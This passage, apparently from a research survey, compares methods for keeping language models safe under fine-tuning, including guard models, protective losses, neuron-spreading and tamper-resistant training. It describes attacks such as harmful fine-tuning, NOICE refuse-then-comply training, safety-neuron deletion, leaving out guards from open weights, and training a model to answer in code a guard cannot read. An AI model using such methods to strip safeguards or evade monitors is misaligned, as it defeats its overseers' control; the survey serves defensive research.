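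*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a correction that needs no training. The method extracts a safety direction once from an aligned model and turns it into a small weight update, which developers can load into many public fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Fine-tuning had lowered the models' safety scores by about 4.9 points on average, and the update raised them by about 8.5, with little change in general ability. Like SafeGene, it left models safer on average than they were before fine-tuning. A stored update can add safety that the model never had, so neither result shows that the original safeguards came back.

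### Generating a safety network for each model

A single stored correction may not suit every fine-tuned model. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) criticises earlier repairs for assuming that one does, and proposes a pre-trained system that converts a finished adapter's weights into safer ones. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and generates a separate classifier for each model.

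The classifier is a side network much like the ladder adapter. It has 12 layers and 3–4% as many parameters as the host. It reads the host's hidden states and gives each prompt a harm score from 0 to 1. Prompts that score above 0.5 get a refusal, and the host answers the rest as usual.

A *hypernetwork*, meaning a network whose output is the weights of another network, generates the classifier. The system first runs 50 prompts from the customer's domain through the fine-tuned model and averages the last token's hidden state at each layer $l$:

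$$a_l = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} h_l(x_i).$$

These averages form a *fingerprint* of the model. The hypernetwork converts the fingerprint into the side network's weights in a single pass, which takes less than a minute on one GPU. This step needs no harmful examples and no further training.

To build the hypernetwork, Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned each host model on 18 datasets and trained a side network for each resulting model, using about 7,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and harmless prompts from the dataset used to fine-tune that model. The hypernetwork learned to reproduce the weights of these side networks and to generate side networks that classify prompts correctly. The researchers then tested it on models fine-tuned on four other datasets. They repeated this for three different splits of the data, which gave 12 test models for each host.

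The table gives averages over those models. OneShot, the main baseline, repairs a fine-tuned model by training it on one safety example.

| Host and measure | Original | Fine-tuned | OneShot | HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, harmful answers on HEx-PHI | 4.0% | 22.2% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, task accuracy | 47.7% | 69.3% | 54.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2-7B, harmful answers on HEx-PHI | 4.7% | 30.8% | 6.6% | 0.1% |
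| Qwen2-7B, task accuracy | 53.4% | 73.0% | 66.6% | 72.8% |

Across three sets of harmful prompts, the fine-tuned models' average harmful rates were 19% to 31%. HyperSafe kept the rate below 1% on every test model. Accuracy fell by less than one point on average, although the Llama model lost 3.5 points on news classification and 3.4 on Dolly.

Two further results make it less clear that each model needs its own side network. The researchers moved side networks generated for LoRA-tuned versions of Llama to versions fully fine-tuned for the same tasks. Without any regeneration, the average harmful rate of the fully fine-tuned versions fell from 14.6% to 0.1%. When the researchers made the fingerprints without domain-specific prompts, the harmful rate rose only from 0.1% to 0.3%, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. They did not try one fixed side network on all the models, so it isn't clear how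 much generating a new network for each model improves on reattaching the same one.

A test of false refusals should also accompany the near-zero harmful rates. The side networks learned to distinguish harmful prompts from exam questions, maths problems and everyday instructions, a fairly easy contrast. Safe Transformer's classifier learned from a similar contrast and then rejected two-thirds of XSTest's safe prompts. HyperSafe's task accuracy shows that it rarely blocks ordinary work, but Aliev and colleagues did not test it on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

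How well the hypernetwork works also depends on the kinds of fine-tuning included in its training. When the researchers left out instruction-following datasets, the average harmful rate in one split rose from 0.05% to 4.88%. Leaving out maths and code, or reading and question-answering, made little difference.

### A separate model as the guard

A guard model is the most separate kind of safety component. Fine-tuning the host model doesn't change the guard's parameters or how it classifies a given request.

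Fine-tuning can still make the combined system less safe, because the host itself refuses some of the harmful requests that the guard misses. When Sun and colleagues put Llama Guard 3 in front of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 34.8% to 20.4%. The guard therefore missed more than half of the prompts that the host alone would have answered harmfully. If fine-tuning weakened the host's refusals, more of the harmful requests that the guard missed would succeed, even though the guard itself had not changed.

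Fine-tuning also causes a problem for a guard that reads the host's answers, because it changes how the host writes. A host fine-tuned on legal contracts or a company's private data format may produce harmful text unlike anything in the guard's training data. A hostile customer could train the host to answer in a code that the guard can't read.

Aliev and colleagues argue that general-purpose guards may miss harmful behaviour tied to the format of a new task, but their experiments do not isolate this effect. They compared HyperSafe with Llama Guard 4 on harmful prompts, not on unusual answers. Llama Guard 4 missed 6.5% of the harmful prompts from AdvBench, 6.7% from HEx-PHI and 53.6% from BeaverTails, while HyperSafe missed almost none. HyperSafe had an advantage on BeaverTails because it had trained on other prompts from that collection. They also did not compare the two classifiers' false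 alarms on the same harmless prompts, so these figures don't show which is better.

Guard models take a lot of computation to run. In the tests by Krishna and colleagues, a guard the size of the host doubled the computation. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, more than either of HyperSafe's hosts. But a provider can use one guard for every customer's model, whatever its architecture, and doesn't need to refit it after each round of fine-tuning.

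This stability depends on leaving the guard's own weights unchanged. Fine-tuning a guard, for example to suit a company's field, can damage it in the same way as any other language model. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) examines this risk by training WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and IBM's Granite Guardian on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples.

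## Protecting trained-in safety during fine-tuning without a separate component

Many experiments compare separate safety components with a model that had no protection during fine-tuning. A provider can also protect trained-in safety without a new component, by choosing gentler training settings or changing the loss. A model fine-tuned this way is a fairer comparison, and it often loses very little safety on harmless data.

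### How much depends on the training settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poorly chosen training settings cause much of the damage to safety usually blamed on fine-tuning itself. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches whose gradients they combined before each update. When a setting slowed learning, they trained for longer to compensate. The best settings cut the attack success rate on AdvBench from 16.0% to 4.6% and raised the model's MT-Bench score from 4.5 to 4.9 out of 10. On Alpaca, the attack success rate fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, and the MT-Bench score dropped slightly.

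In these rates, any answer without a standard refusal phrase counts as a successful attack. Better settings helped other models too, lowering the rate from 63.5% to 13.3% on Qwen2.5-3B. They helped less against disguised requests. On WildJailbreak, the Llama model's rate fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%, and its score on complex but harmless prompts also fell, from 80.5% to 74.8%.

The choice of data also mattered. The attack success rate was 0.2% or less after training on samples of ORCA, another public instruction collection. Using LoRA reduced the rate after training on Dolly to 3.7%. In Li and Kim's experiments, however, which used higher learning rates for LoRA, it damaged safety more than full fine-tuning did.

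Kim and colleagues suggest that refusals survive only in a fairly small region around the original weights, which large updates can leave. When they added random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared at a level where general performance had only begun to decline. They therefore also tried keeping a running average of the weights,

$$\bar{\theta}_t = \eta\,\bar{\theta}_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t,$$

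where $\theta_t$ is the model's weights after update $t$. This lowered the rate to 2.7% on Dolly and 3.1% on Alpaca without any safety data. They say the average retains the original model's safety, but the formula makes that doubtful. With $\eta = 0.25$, the best value in their tests, the original weights make up less than a millionth of the average after ten updates. If training instead continues from the averaged weights, the formula simply makes each update a quarter smaller, much like a lower learning rate.

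Fine-tuning settings also affect *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave more broadly. In a LessWrong post, Jason reports that emergent misalignment is worse with optimisers that concentrate the LoRA update in fewer directions.

### Limiting changes to the first tokens

Qi and colleagues, who had found that refusal training mostly affects an answer's first few tokens, designed a loss that protects those tokens:

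$$L = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to the next token of the desired answer, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the original chat model's probability for it, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The gradient at each token is the ordinary one multiplied by

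$$w_t = 2\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\left[\log \pi_{\text{aligned}} - \log \pi_\theta\right]\right).$$

At the start, the two models are identical and $w_t = 1$. If training then raises the probability of "Sure" from 1% to 10%, $w_t$ drops to 0.02 with $\beta_t = 2$, so training barely raises the probability further, but only to 0.89 with $\beta_t = 0.1$. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

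Because the constraint has no effect at the very start, they also used a *warm-up*, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. In their main results, they compare the new loss with warm-up against ordinary training without it, and in an appendix they separate the effects of the loss and the warm-up. The table gives Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rates on HEx-PHI, which started between 0% and 1.7%.

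| Training data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | First-token loss | First-token loss, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| "Obedient agent" examples | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |

For the summaries and database queries, warm-up alone achieved at least 97% of the improvement and barely reduced task performance. The first-token loss with warm-up lowered maths accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. But warm-up did nothing against the 100 harmful examples, where the first-token loss was essential.

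Ten gentle updates can matter this much because chat models assign high probability to openings like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while task data usually start with the bare answer. This mismatch produces very large gradients on the first tokens. With ordinary training on the summaries, the attack success rate was already 22.1% after ten updates and only 25.5% after more than 600. This explanation fits Bach and colleagues' finding that large-gradient examples with short answers do the most damage.

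Protecting every token equally keeps attack success low but harms useful fine-tuning. With $\beta_t = 2$ throughout the answer, attack success fell from 1.5% before training to 0.5% after training on the harmful examples. A model trained on maths with the same setting scored 2.1% on maths, down from 25.5% before training. An attacker can also exploit a defence that focuses on the opening tokens. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an attack called NOICE, which trains a model on harmless requests with answers that first refuse and then comply, so the opening tokens still look safe.

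Qi and colleagues' other method, deep alignment, is applied before fine-tuning and makes the model's safety more durable. After ordinary fine-tuning on the dialogue summaries, a deeply aligned Llama-2 had an attack success rate of 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the standard model. Fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples still raised the deeply aligned model's rate to 55.2%. These tests used direct requests, which may be why deep alignment held up better after fine-tuning on harmless data here than in *Any-Depth Alignment*.

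### Constraining safety tokens

Two methods from 2026 protect specific tokens wherever they appear in an answer. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compare a chat model with its base model on safe answers to harmful questions. They select the 50 tokens whose probability the chat model raises most on average. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and a comma. Raising the scores of the selected tokens in Qwen2.5-7B cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random tokens had almost no effect.

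Their method, PACT, trains with

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{KL}}^{\text{safety}}.$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, and $\lambda$ is 3. The second term measures how far the model's probabilities for the safety tokens have moved from those of the original chat model, giving more weight to the more important tokens. It does not constrain the probabilities for other tokens.

Harmful training examples are a problem for this kind of loss because the original model has to predict the next token partway through a harmful answer, where it is less likely to refuse. PACT therefore mixes in a second prediction, which the original model makes from the answer so far, without the request.

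The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on 5,000 news classification examples, replacing some of them with harmful ones. The table lists attack success on HarmBench, then task accuracy. The original model had an attack success rate of 7.0% and a task accuracy of 83.2%.

| Harmful share of the data | Plain fine-tuning | First-token loss | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0%, 90.9% | 7.5%, 90.2% | 6.0%, 88.6% |
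| 5% | 93.0%, 91.2% | 42.0%, 90.0% | 9.0%, 89.6% |
| 10% | 95.0%, 89.9% | 45.5%, 89.3% | 13.5%, 89.1% |

Fine-tuning on clean data caused little loss of safety for PACT to prevent, and PACT lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. With harmful data, PACT protected safety far better than the first-token loss, which did much worse here than in Qi and colleagues' own tests. PACT's protection varied with the task and model. When 10% of the data was harmful and the rest was school maths, attack success with PACT was 29.5% on Qwen and 0.0% on Llama-3.1-8B.

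In PACT's ablation, adding the prediction made without the request reduced attack success more than selecting and weighting tokens did. With 10% harmful data, constraining the whole vocabulary gave an attack success rate of 73.0%. Restricting the constraint to safety tokens lowered this to 69.0%, weighting them by importance lowered it to 51.5%, and adding the prediction lowered it to 10.5%. Wang and colleagues did not try that prediction with the whole vocabulary, so it may not need special tokens at all. They also did not test whether PACT makes models refuse harmless requests.

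Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, use a simpler penalty. They pick words from typical refusals, such as "I" and "cannot", and add to the ordinary loss

$$\frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\ell_{t,k}^{\text{original}} - \ell_{t,k}^{\text{tuned}}\right)^2,$$

where $\ell_{t,k}$ is a model's logit for safety token $k$ at position $t$, $T$ is the length of the text and $K$ is the number of safety tokens.

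Plain rank-16 LoRA training on Alpaca left Llama-2-7B-Chat with a harmful-response rate of 23.7%. Using the penalty to protect the word "I" during the same training held the rate to 2.9%, slightly better than SaLoRA's 3.5%. After training on 100 harmful examples, the rate was 0.0% with the penalty and 62.3% without it. On Llama-3-8B, protecting both "I" and "cannot" held the rate to 4.0%, compared with 47.3% for plain LoRA and 12.7% before training. The loss on held-out Alpaca data rose only from 0.79 to 0.80–0.81, and each training step took about a third longer.

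Using randomly chosen tokens also improved safety in the Alpaca test, so part of the benefit must come from keeping the model's outputs close to the original in general. Stability may also contribute. On commonsense questions, plain LoRA's average accuracy fell from 66.8% at rank 16 to 50.8% at rank 32, while the penalised model stayed at about 67.5%.

All these losses control average changes, which can hide a few serious failures. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes limiting the rate of safety regressions instead.

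### Spreading safety to other neurons

A developer can also try to make a model's safety more robust before releasing it. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) starts from the finding that deleting a few per cent of a model's neurons can stop it from refusing harmful requests. The paper's method, ABS-Align, trains the model to refuse without those neurons.

To find them, the researchers run pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmful and one harmless, through the model and select the neurons whose activations differ most. They freeze the selected neurons and switch off the most important ones. Then they train the rest of the model with DPO on 1,000 pairs of better and worse answers, plus 1,000 harmless examples, and switch off more of the selected neurons at regular intervals. By the end of training, the model has to refuse without any of the selected neurons. They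 then switch all of these neurons back on.

They tested two attacks that delete safety neurons (TwinBreak and NeuroStrike), one that removes the refusal direction, and ten ways of rewording harmful requests. The first three rows of the table give StrongREJECT scores from 0 to 1, and the last row gives the share of requests fulfilled.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after | Llama-3.2-3B, before | Llama-3.2-3B, after |
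|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinBreak | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| NeuroStrike | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Ten rewordings, average | 48.3% | 17.8% | 53.1% | 33.0% |

Extra safety training explains only part of the improvement. On Gemma-2-2B, the same training with no neurons switched off lowered the TwinBreak score from 0.71 to 0.52, and switching off random neurons lowered it to 0.50, while the full method lowered it to 0.23. False refusals on XSTest stayed at 4% or less on all four models, though the training included other safe prompts from XSTest.

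Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not test fine-tuning attacks, which they explicitly place outside their threat model, and they report no tests of later benign fine-tuning. They found that the model depended less on the neurons they had identified, but did not measure how widely safety had spread.

Similar methods leave the same gap. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) spreads safety across neurons while the model learns a customer's task, by repeatedly finding the current safety neurons and training the model to refuse without them. The paper tests the model after that training with jailbreak prompts and neuron deletion, but not with a second round of fine-tuning. NeuronGuard also trains on harmful requests paired with refusals, which is a form of replay. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) applies the idea to attention heads, switching some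 off at random during training.

### Whether concentration makes safety fragile

The argument for spreading safety across the model is convincing for attacks that delete particular parts, but weaker for fine-tuning, which can change every weight it trains without first locating the safety neurons.

Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score exceeds its compliance score, and the compliance score starts at 1. One model gets a refusal score of 3 from a single neuron, and another gets 1 from each of three neurons. Deleting one of these neurons makes the first model comply, but the second still refuses because its refusal score is 2. If fine-tuning instead raises the compliance score to 5, both models comply. A third model, with three neurons that each contribute 3, still refuses in both cases. It resists fine-tuning because its total refusal score is 9, not because that score is spread across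 several neurons.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, point out that refusal in existing models involves several directions in the hidden states, yet removing one is enough to disable it. They therefore train the model to refuse with all the previously found directions removed, so that each new direction can produce refusals without the others. This lowered the average success rate of six jailbreaks to 1.6%, but they did not test whether the protection survives later fine-tuning.

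The experiments on frozen neurons also suggest that the concentration of safety in a few neurons isn't the main problem. If fine-tuning did its damage by changing those neurons, freezing them should have prevented most of it, but in the harsher runs it prevented very little. Concentration can even make protection easier. Refusals depend heavily on a few output tokens, so a provider can use the first-token loss to limit how much fine-tuning changes those tokens and leave the rest unconstrained.

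A separate safety component is highly concentrated, sometimes in a single probe. That makes it easy to delete, but a provider can prevent the fine-tuner from accessing it. To test whether spreading safety out helps it survive fine-tuning, someone would have to take an ABS-Align model and a model with equally strong but concentrated safety, and fine-tune both on the same data.

### A fairer comparison for separate components

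When the fine-tuning data is harmless, separate components could appear to have a large advantage mostly because they are compared with unprotected fine-tuning. Two experiments from the previous section also tested methods that work on the model's own refusals, which allows a rough estimate of this effect. On Qwen2.5-7B, SaLoRA achieved 78% of the SafeGene adapter's reduction in attack success. Retraining on one safety example (OneShot) achieved 90% of HyperSafe's reduction in harmful answers on Llama-3-8B and 79% on Qwen2-7B, though it reduced task accuracy far more.

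When simpler methods protect safety almost as well as a separate component, the component's remaining advantage may be that it interferes less with the task. Neither experiment tried warm-up or a first-token loss, which might have narrowed the gap further with less harm to task performance.

The answer is less certain when the fine-tuning data includes harmful examples. Attack success rose by 30 points less with UpSafe°C's frozen safety experts than with ordinary safety training, but the ordinary training had no protection during fine-tuning. When PACT was tested on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same ratio of maths to harmful data, no HarmBench attacks succeeded afterwards. Similar protection might therefore have removed much of the 30-point difference. However, UpSafe°C's test used disguised jailbreak prompts, which are harder to refuse, and 29.5% of HarmBench attacks still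 succeeded on Qwen with PACT.

A weak baseline is least likely to explain the probe's lead in *Any-Depth Alignment*, because the model there had to stop after 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and the first-token loss barely constrains anything beyond the fifth token. PACT constrains the whole answer, but nobody has tested it on harmful answers already in progress.

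## What survives when the attacker has the model's weights

In all the defences compared so far, the provider still controls something, such as the training data, the loss, the list of frozen weights or the software that runs the model. An attacker who downloads the weights controls all of these.

### Why a separate part is easy to leave out

Coded enforcement loses its main advantage once an attacker has the model's weights. Probes, guard models and stop rules are extra steps in the program that runs the model, and the attacker can leave them out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such external tools as trivial for users to disable. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) also notes that control mechanisms can't constrain inputs and outputs once users hold the weights. The probe in *Any-Depth Alignment* withstood adversarial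 fine-tuning, but an attacker could still run the model without it.

Safety experts, safety bits and frozen neurons are part of the network, so they are harder to leave out, but an attacker can still change them. Freezing is only an instruction to the training software to skip certain weights. The weights themselves don't enforce it, so anyone who later fine-tunes the model will update them unless they give the same instruction.

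Researchers who develop such methods often acknowledge this limit, as Xhonneux and colleagues did for their red flag token. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench*, a benchmark of tamper resistance, that defences applied during or after fine-tuning depend on a central party controlling the fine-tuning. That rules out the protective losses and the reattached adapters too, leaving only the defences the developer builds into the weights before release.

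Separate components can still be worth publishing with a model. Casper and colleagues think filters can be very valuable, and a company that wants its fine-tuned model to stay safe has good reason to keep them on. But people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and a developer can't recall copies that are in circulation.

A developer could also hold back part of the model. In a *split deployment*, some layers run on the user's machine and the rest run on the provider's servers, where the user could not access a safety component. Casper and colleagues discuss this as a possible step before full release. But attackers may be able to reconstruct the withheld layers, and the user's machine and the servers have to exchange data for every token.

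### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-resistant training* is meant to make the weights themselves hard to misuse. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) introduced an early version that made it harder to fine-tune a language model to extract demographic information. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea for modern chat models with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance).

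TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or a method that suppresses dangerous knowledge. This first safeguard doesn't need to resist tampering. The training then repeats four steps:

1. In the *inner loop*, the software copies the current weights $\theta$ and fine-tunes the copy on dangerous material for 64 steps. The result is $\text{attack}(\theta)$.
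2. It measures a tamper-resistance loss, $L_{\text{TR}}$, on the attacked copy. This loss is low if the copy still behaves safely.
3. It estimates how to change the starting weights so that the attacked copy would have had a lower loss, and averages this estimate over several simulated attacks.
4. In the *outer loop*, it updates the starting weights accordingly, while also training them to keep the model's useful abilities. It then discards the attacked copies.

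The full objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first term is the average loss over simulated attacks. The second, $L_{\text{retain}}$, is the ordinary text-prediction loss on harmless data plus a penalty for changing the hidden states on that data. The two $\lambda$ values weight the two terms.

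An exact version of the third step would have to trace the effect of each starting weight through all 64 training steps, which would take a lot of compute. TAR instead writes the attacked weights as $\theta + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change made by the attack, and treats $\delta$ as fixed. It then computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the starting weights. This is an approximation, since a different starting point would have led to a different $\delta$.

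The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ was crucial. Earlier work had tried to maximise the attacker's own loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to produce a huge loss in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then quickly recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they therefore maximised the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, which pushes it towards giving every possible next token the same probability. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

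They tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They ran 26 fine-tuning attacks in biology and 24 in each of the other two fields, usually for 500 steps. The attacks differed in data, optimiser, learning rate and batch size, and in whether they trained all the weights or only a few added ones. In the table, "best earlier method" means the earlier method with the lowest accuracy after the attacks. Random guessing would score 25%.

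| Field | No safeguard | Best earlier method, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | Accuracy on other subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

TAR kept accuracy on the restricted knowledge close to chance after most attacks, but accuracy on other subjects fell by 10.6 points on average. Its protection also varied against attacks that trained only a few parameters and against some learning rates not used in its training.

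The results for refusal were much weaker. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate on HarmBench was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. (The TAR figure is from the paper's table; its text gives 61.7%.) Even before any attacks, TAR lowered the model's MT-Bench conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3.

### Where tamper resistance stands

Later tests have been less favourable to TAR. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) found that changes as small as a new random seed or prompt template could overturn the original conclusions about TAR and another defence. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that a TAR model regained its restricted biology knowledge within about 65 to 130 steps in four of five settings. In the gentlest setting, the model did not regain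 that knowledge within the full 510 steps.

TamperBench tested nine kinds of attack on 21 open models, five of which had published defences. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 training configurations for each pairing of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general-knowledge score by no more than 10%. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. The published TAR model's highest harmfulness score was 0.12 below that of the undefended model. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. When the team applied TAR themselves, it reduced average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not reduce it on two others.

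The same team also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Tuning the defences' settings helped here. Once tuned, a defence called Booster lowered harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Defences that fail against a determined attacker may therefore still help a provider whose screening misses a few harmful examples.

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the attacker keeps training. They applied six defences, not including TAR, to each of four models, then trained the defended models for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.37 on StrongREJECT. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models' harmfulness scores finished within 0.013 of the undefended model's. One defence kept harmfulness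 below 0.07 throughout on Zephyr-7B, but it had already lowered that model's general score from 0.66 to 0.43. Each run used a single random seed, so the exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern.

Zloczower and colleagues explain this by noting that the defender must first commit to a limited simulation of the attack, such as TAR's 64 steps, and the attacker then chooses how long to train. Rosati and colleagues proved a related limit for a broad class of defences that slow down learning. An attacker who knows enough can restore fast training, and the work required grows only linearly with the model's size. They still think slower learning can help protect against accidental misuse, where nobody is trying to get around it.

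Casper and colleagues report that the best methods withstand several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning when tested independently. Inventors of these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats the figure of several hundred steps for methods that try to make a model forget dangerous abilities. An attacker who can run that many steps can usually run a few thousand.

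### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

All these methods try to restrict a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed that material from the pretraining data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might contain hazardous biology. The strictest filter deleted every document with two or more keywords, about 8% of the pretraining data. A gentler version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the last stage of training and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and they saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

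They then fine-tuned the models on biology papers related to WMDP for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best methods applied after training. They also still lacked the hazardous knowledge after benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a finished model's hidden states on harmful material.

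Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals more easily than it can restore missing knowledge. This is probably because a model that refuses to explain something dangerous may still contain the explanation, so fine-tuning only has to stop the refusal. That change can generalise from very few examples, as it did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the facts were never in the model, the attacker's data has to contain them, and examples about one topic will add little knowledge of another. Methods such as TAR fall in between, because they suppress knowledge that the model once had and may leave much of it recoverable.

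O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from *propensities*, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply. Filtering worked for specialised biology knowledge, but models pretrained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Writing an insult requires no rare facts, and a model can learn to comply from ordinary instructions. So filtering can't replace refusals for most kinds of harm. Its effectiveness may also depend on how developers implement it. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI found one implementation ineffective for gpt-oss.

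Ten thousand steps also took little compute, about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the real obstacle. The WMDP material cost more than $200,000 to produce, and an attacker seeking truly dangerous knowledge couldn't download an equivalent. How much data such an attacker would need is unknown.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. Filtered models answered biology questions well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. Models with both also resisted some other attacks better than models with either one alone, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage containing the answer.

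### Teaching a model to check itself from the start

*Beyond Safe Data* argues that removing dangerous text isn't enough, because a model may work out the dangerous conclusion from safe text. The paper tests this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. A model could learn that a certain drug causes heart failure, which is useful safety information, but was supposed to refuse to name a drug that would cause it. After every text that answered the forbidden question was deleted, the model still answered it 43.2% of the time following benign fine-tuning. Deleting all mention of harmful effects brought that rate close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

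The paper's alternative is *Safety Reflection Pretraining*. It uses a small classifier to label each passage of up to about 100 words in the pretraining data as either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category, and inserts the label as text after the passage. After an unsafe passage, it also inserts an end-of-text token, so the model learns to stop there. Later training on conversations uses the same format. In the artificial world, this cut forbidden answers after benign fine-tuning to 2.2% and kept accuracy at 75.0%.

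The researchers also pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of real text. In the first fine-tuning tests, the provider controlled both the training and the chat software. The provider mixed about 30 of the original safety-formatted examples into the customer's data and made each answer begin with a reflection. The attack success rate was then 0% after training on school maths and 7% after adversarial fine-tuning. For an ordinary model and one pretrained on filtered and rewritten data, the rate rose above 75% after adversarial fine-tuning, even though they also received a few of their own earlier examples.

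Pretraining made the reflections more durable. A model that learned them only in later training lost them quickly under adversarial fine-tuning, though both versions stayed safe after benign fine-tuning. But without the provider's two precautions, the pretrained version's attack success rate rose to 20.75% after benign fine-tuning and 79.5% after adversarial fine-tuning. Teaching the model to check itself from the beginning therefore did not make the check hard to train away, because checking is a learned behavior, more like a refusal than like missing knowledge.

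### Tying safety to useful abilities

Perhaps a durable safeguard should be one that an attacker can't remove without damaging the rest of the model. This is the opposite of putting safety in a separate component. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents a method based on this idea, SEAM, which trains a model to lose its general abilities when someone fine-tunes it on harmful data.

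Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on ordinary instructions. SEAM minimises

$$L = L_{\text{ul}} + \alpha L_{\text{up}} + \beta \cos(g_a, g_b).$$

The first term makes harmful answers less likely, so an attack needs more steps. The second trains the model to refuse harmful requests. The last term pushes the two gradients in opposite directions to create the conflict that causes catastrophic forgetting. If the two gradients are $g_a = (1, 0)$ and $g_b = (-1, 0)$, a training step of size 0.1 on harmful data lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and raises the ordinary loss by the same amount.

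The table shows results for Llama-2-7B when the attacks used kinds of harm that SEAM's training had not covered. Each pair gives a harmfulness score out of 100, then average accuracy on four general benchmarks.

| Strength of harmful fine-tuning | Ordinary model | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
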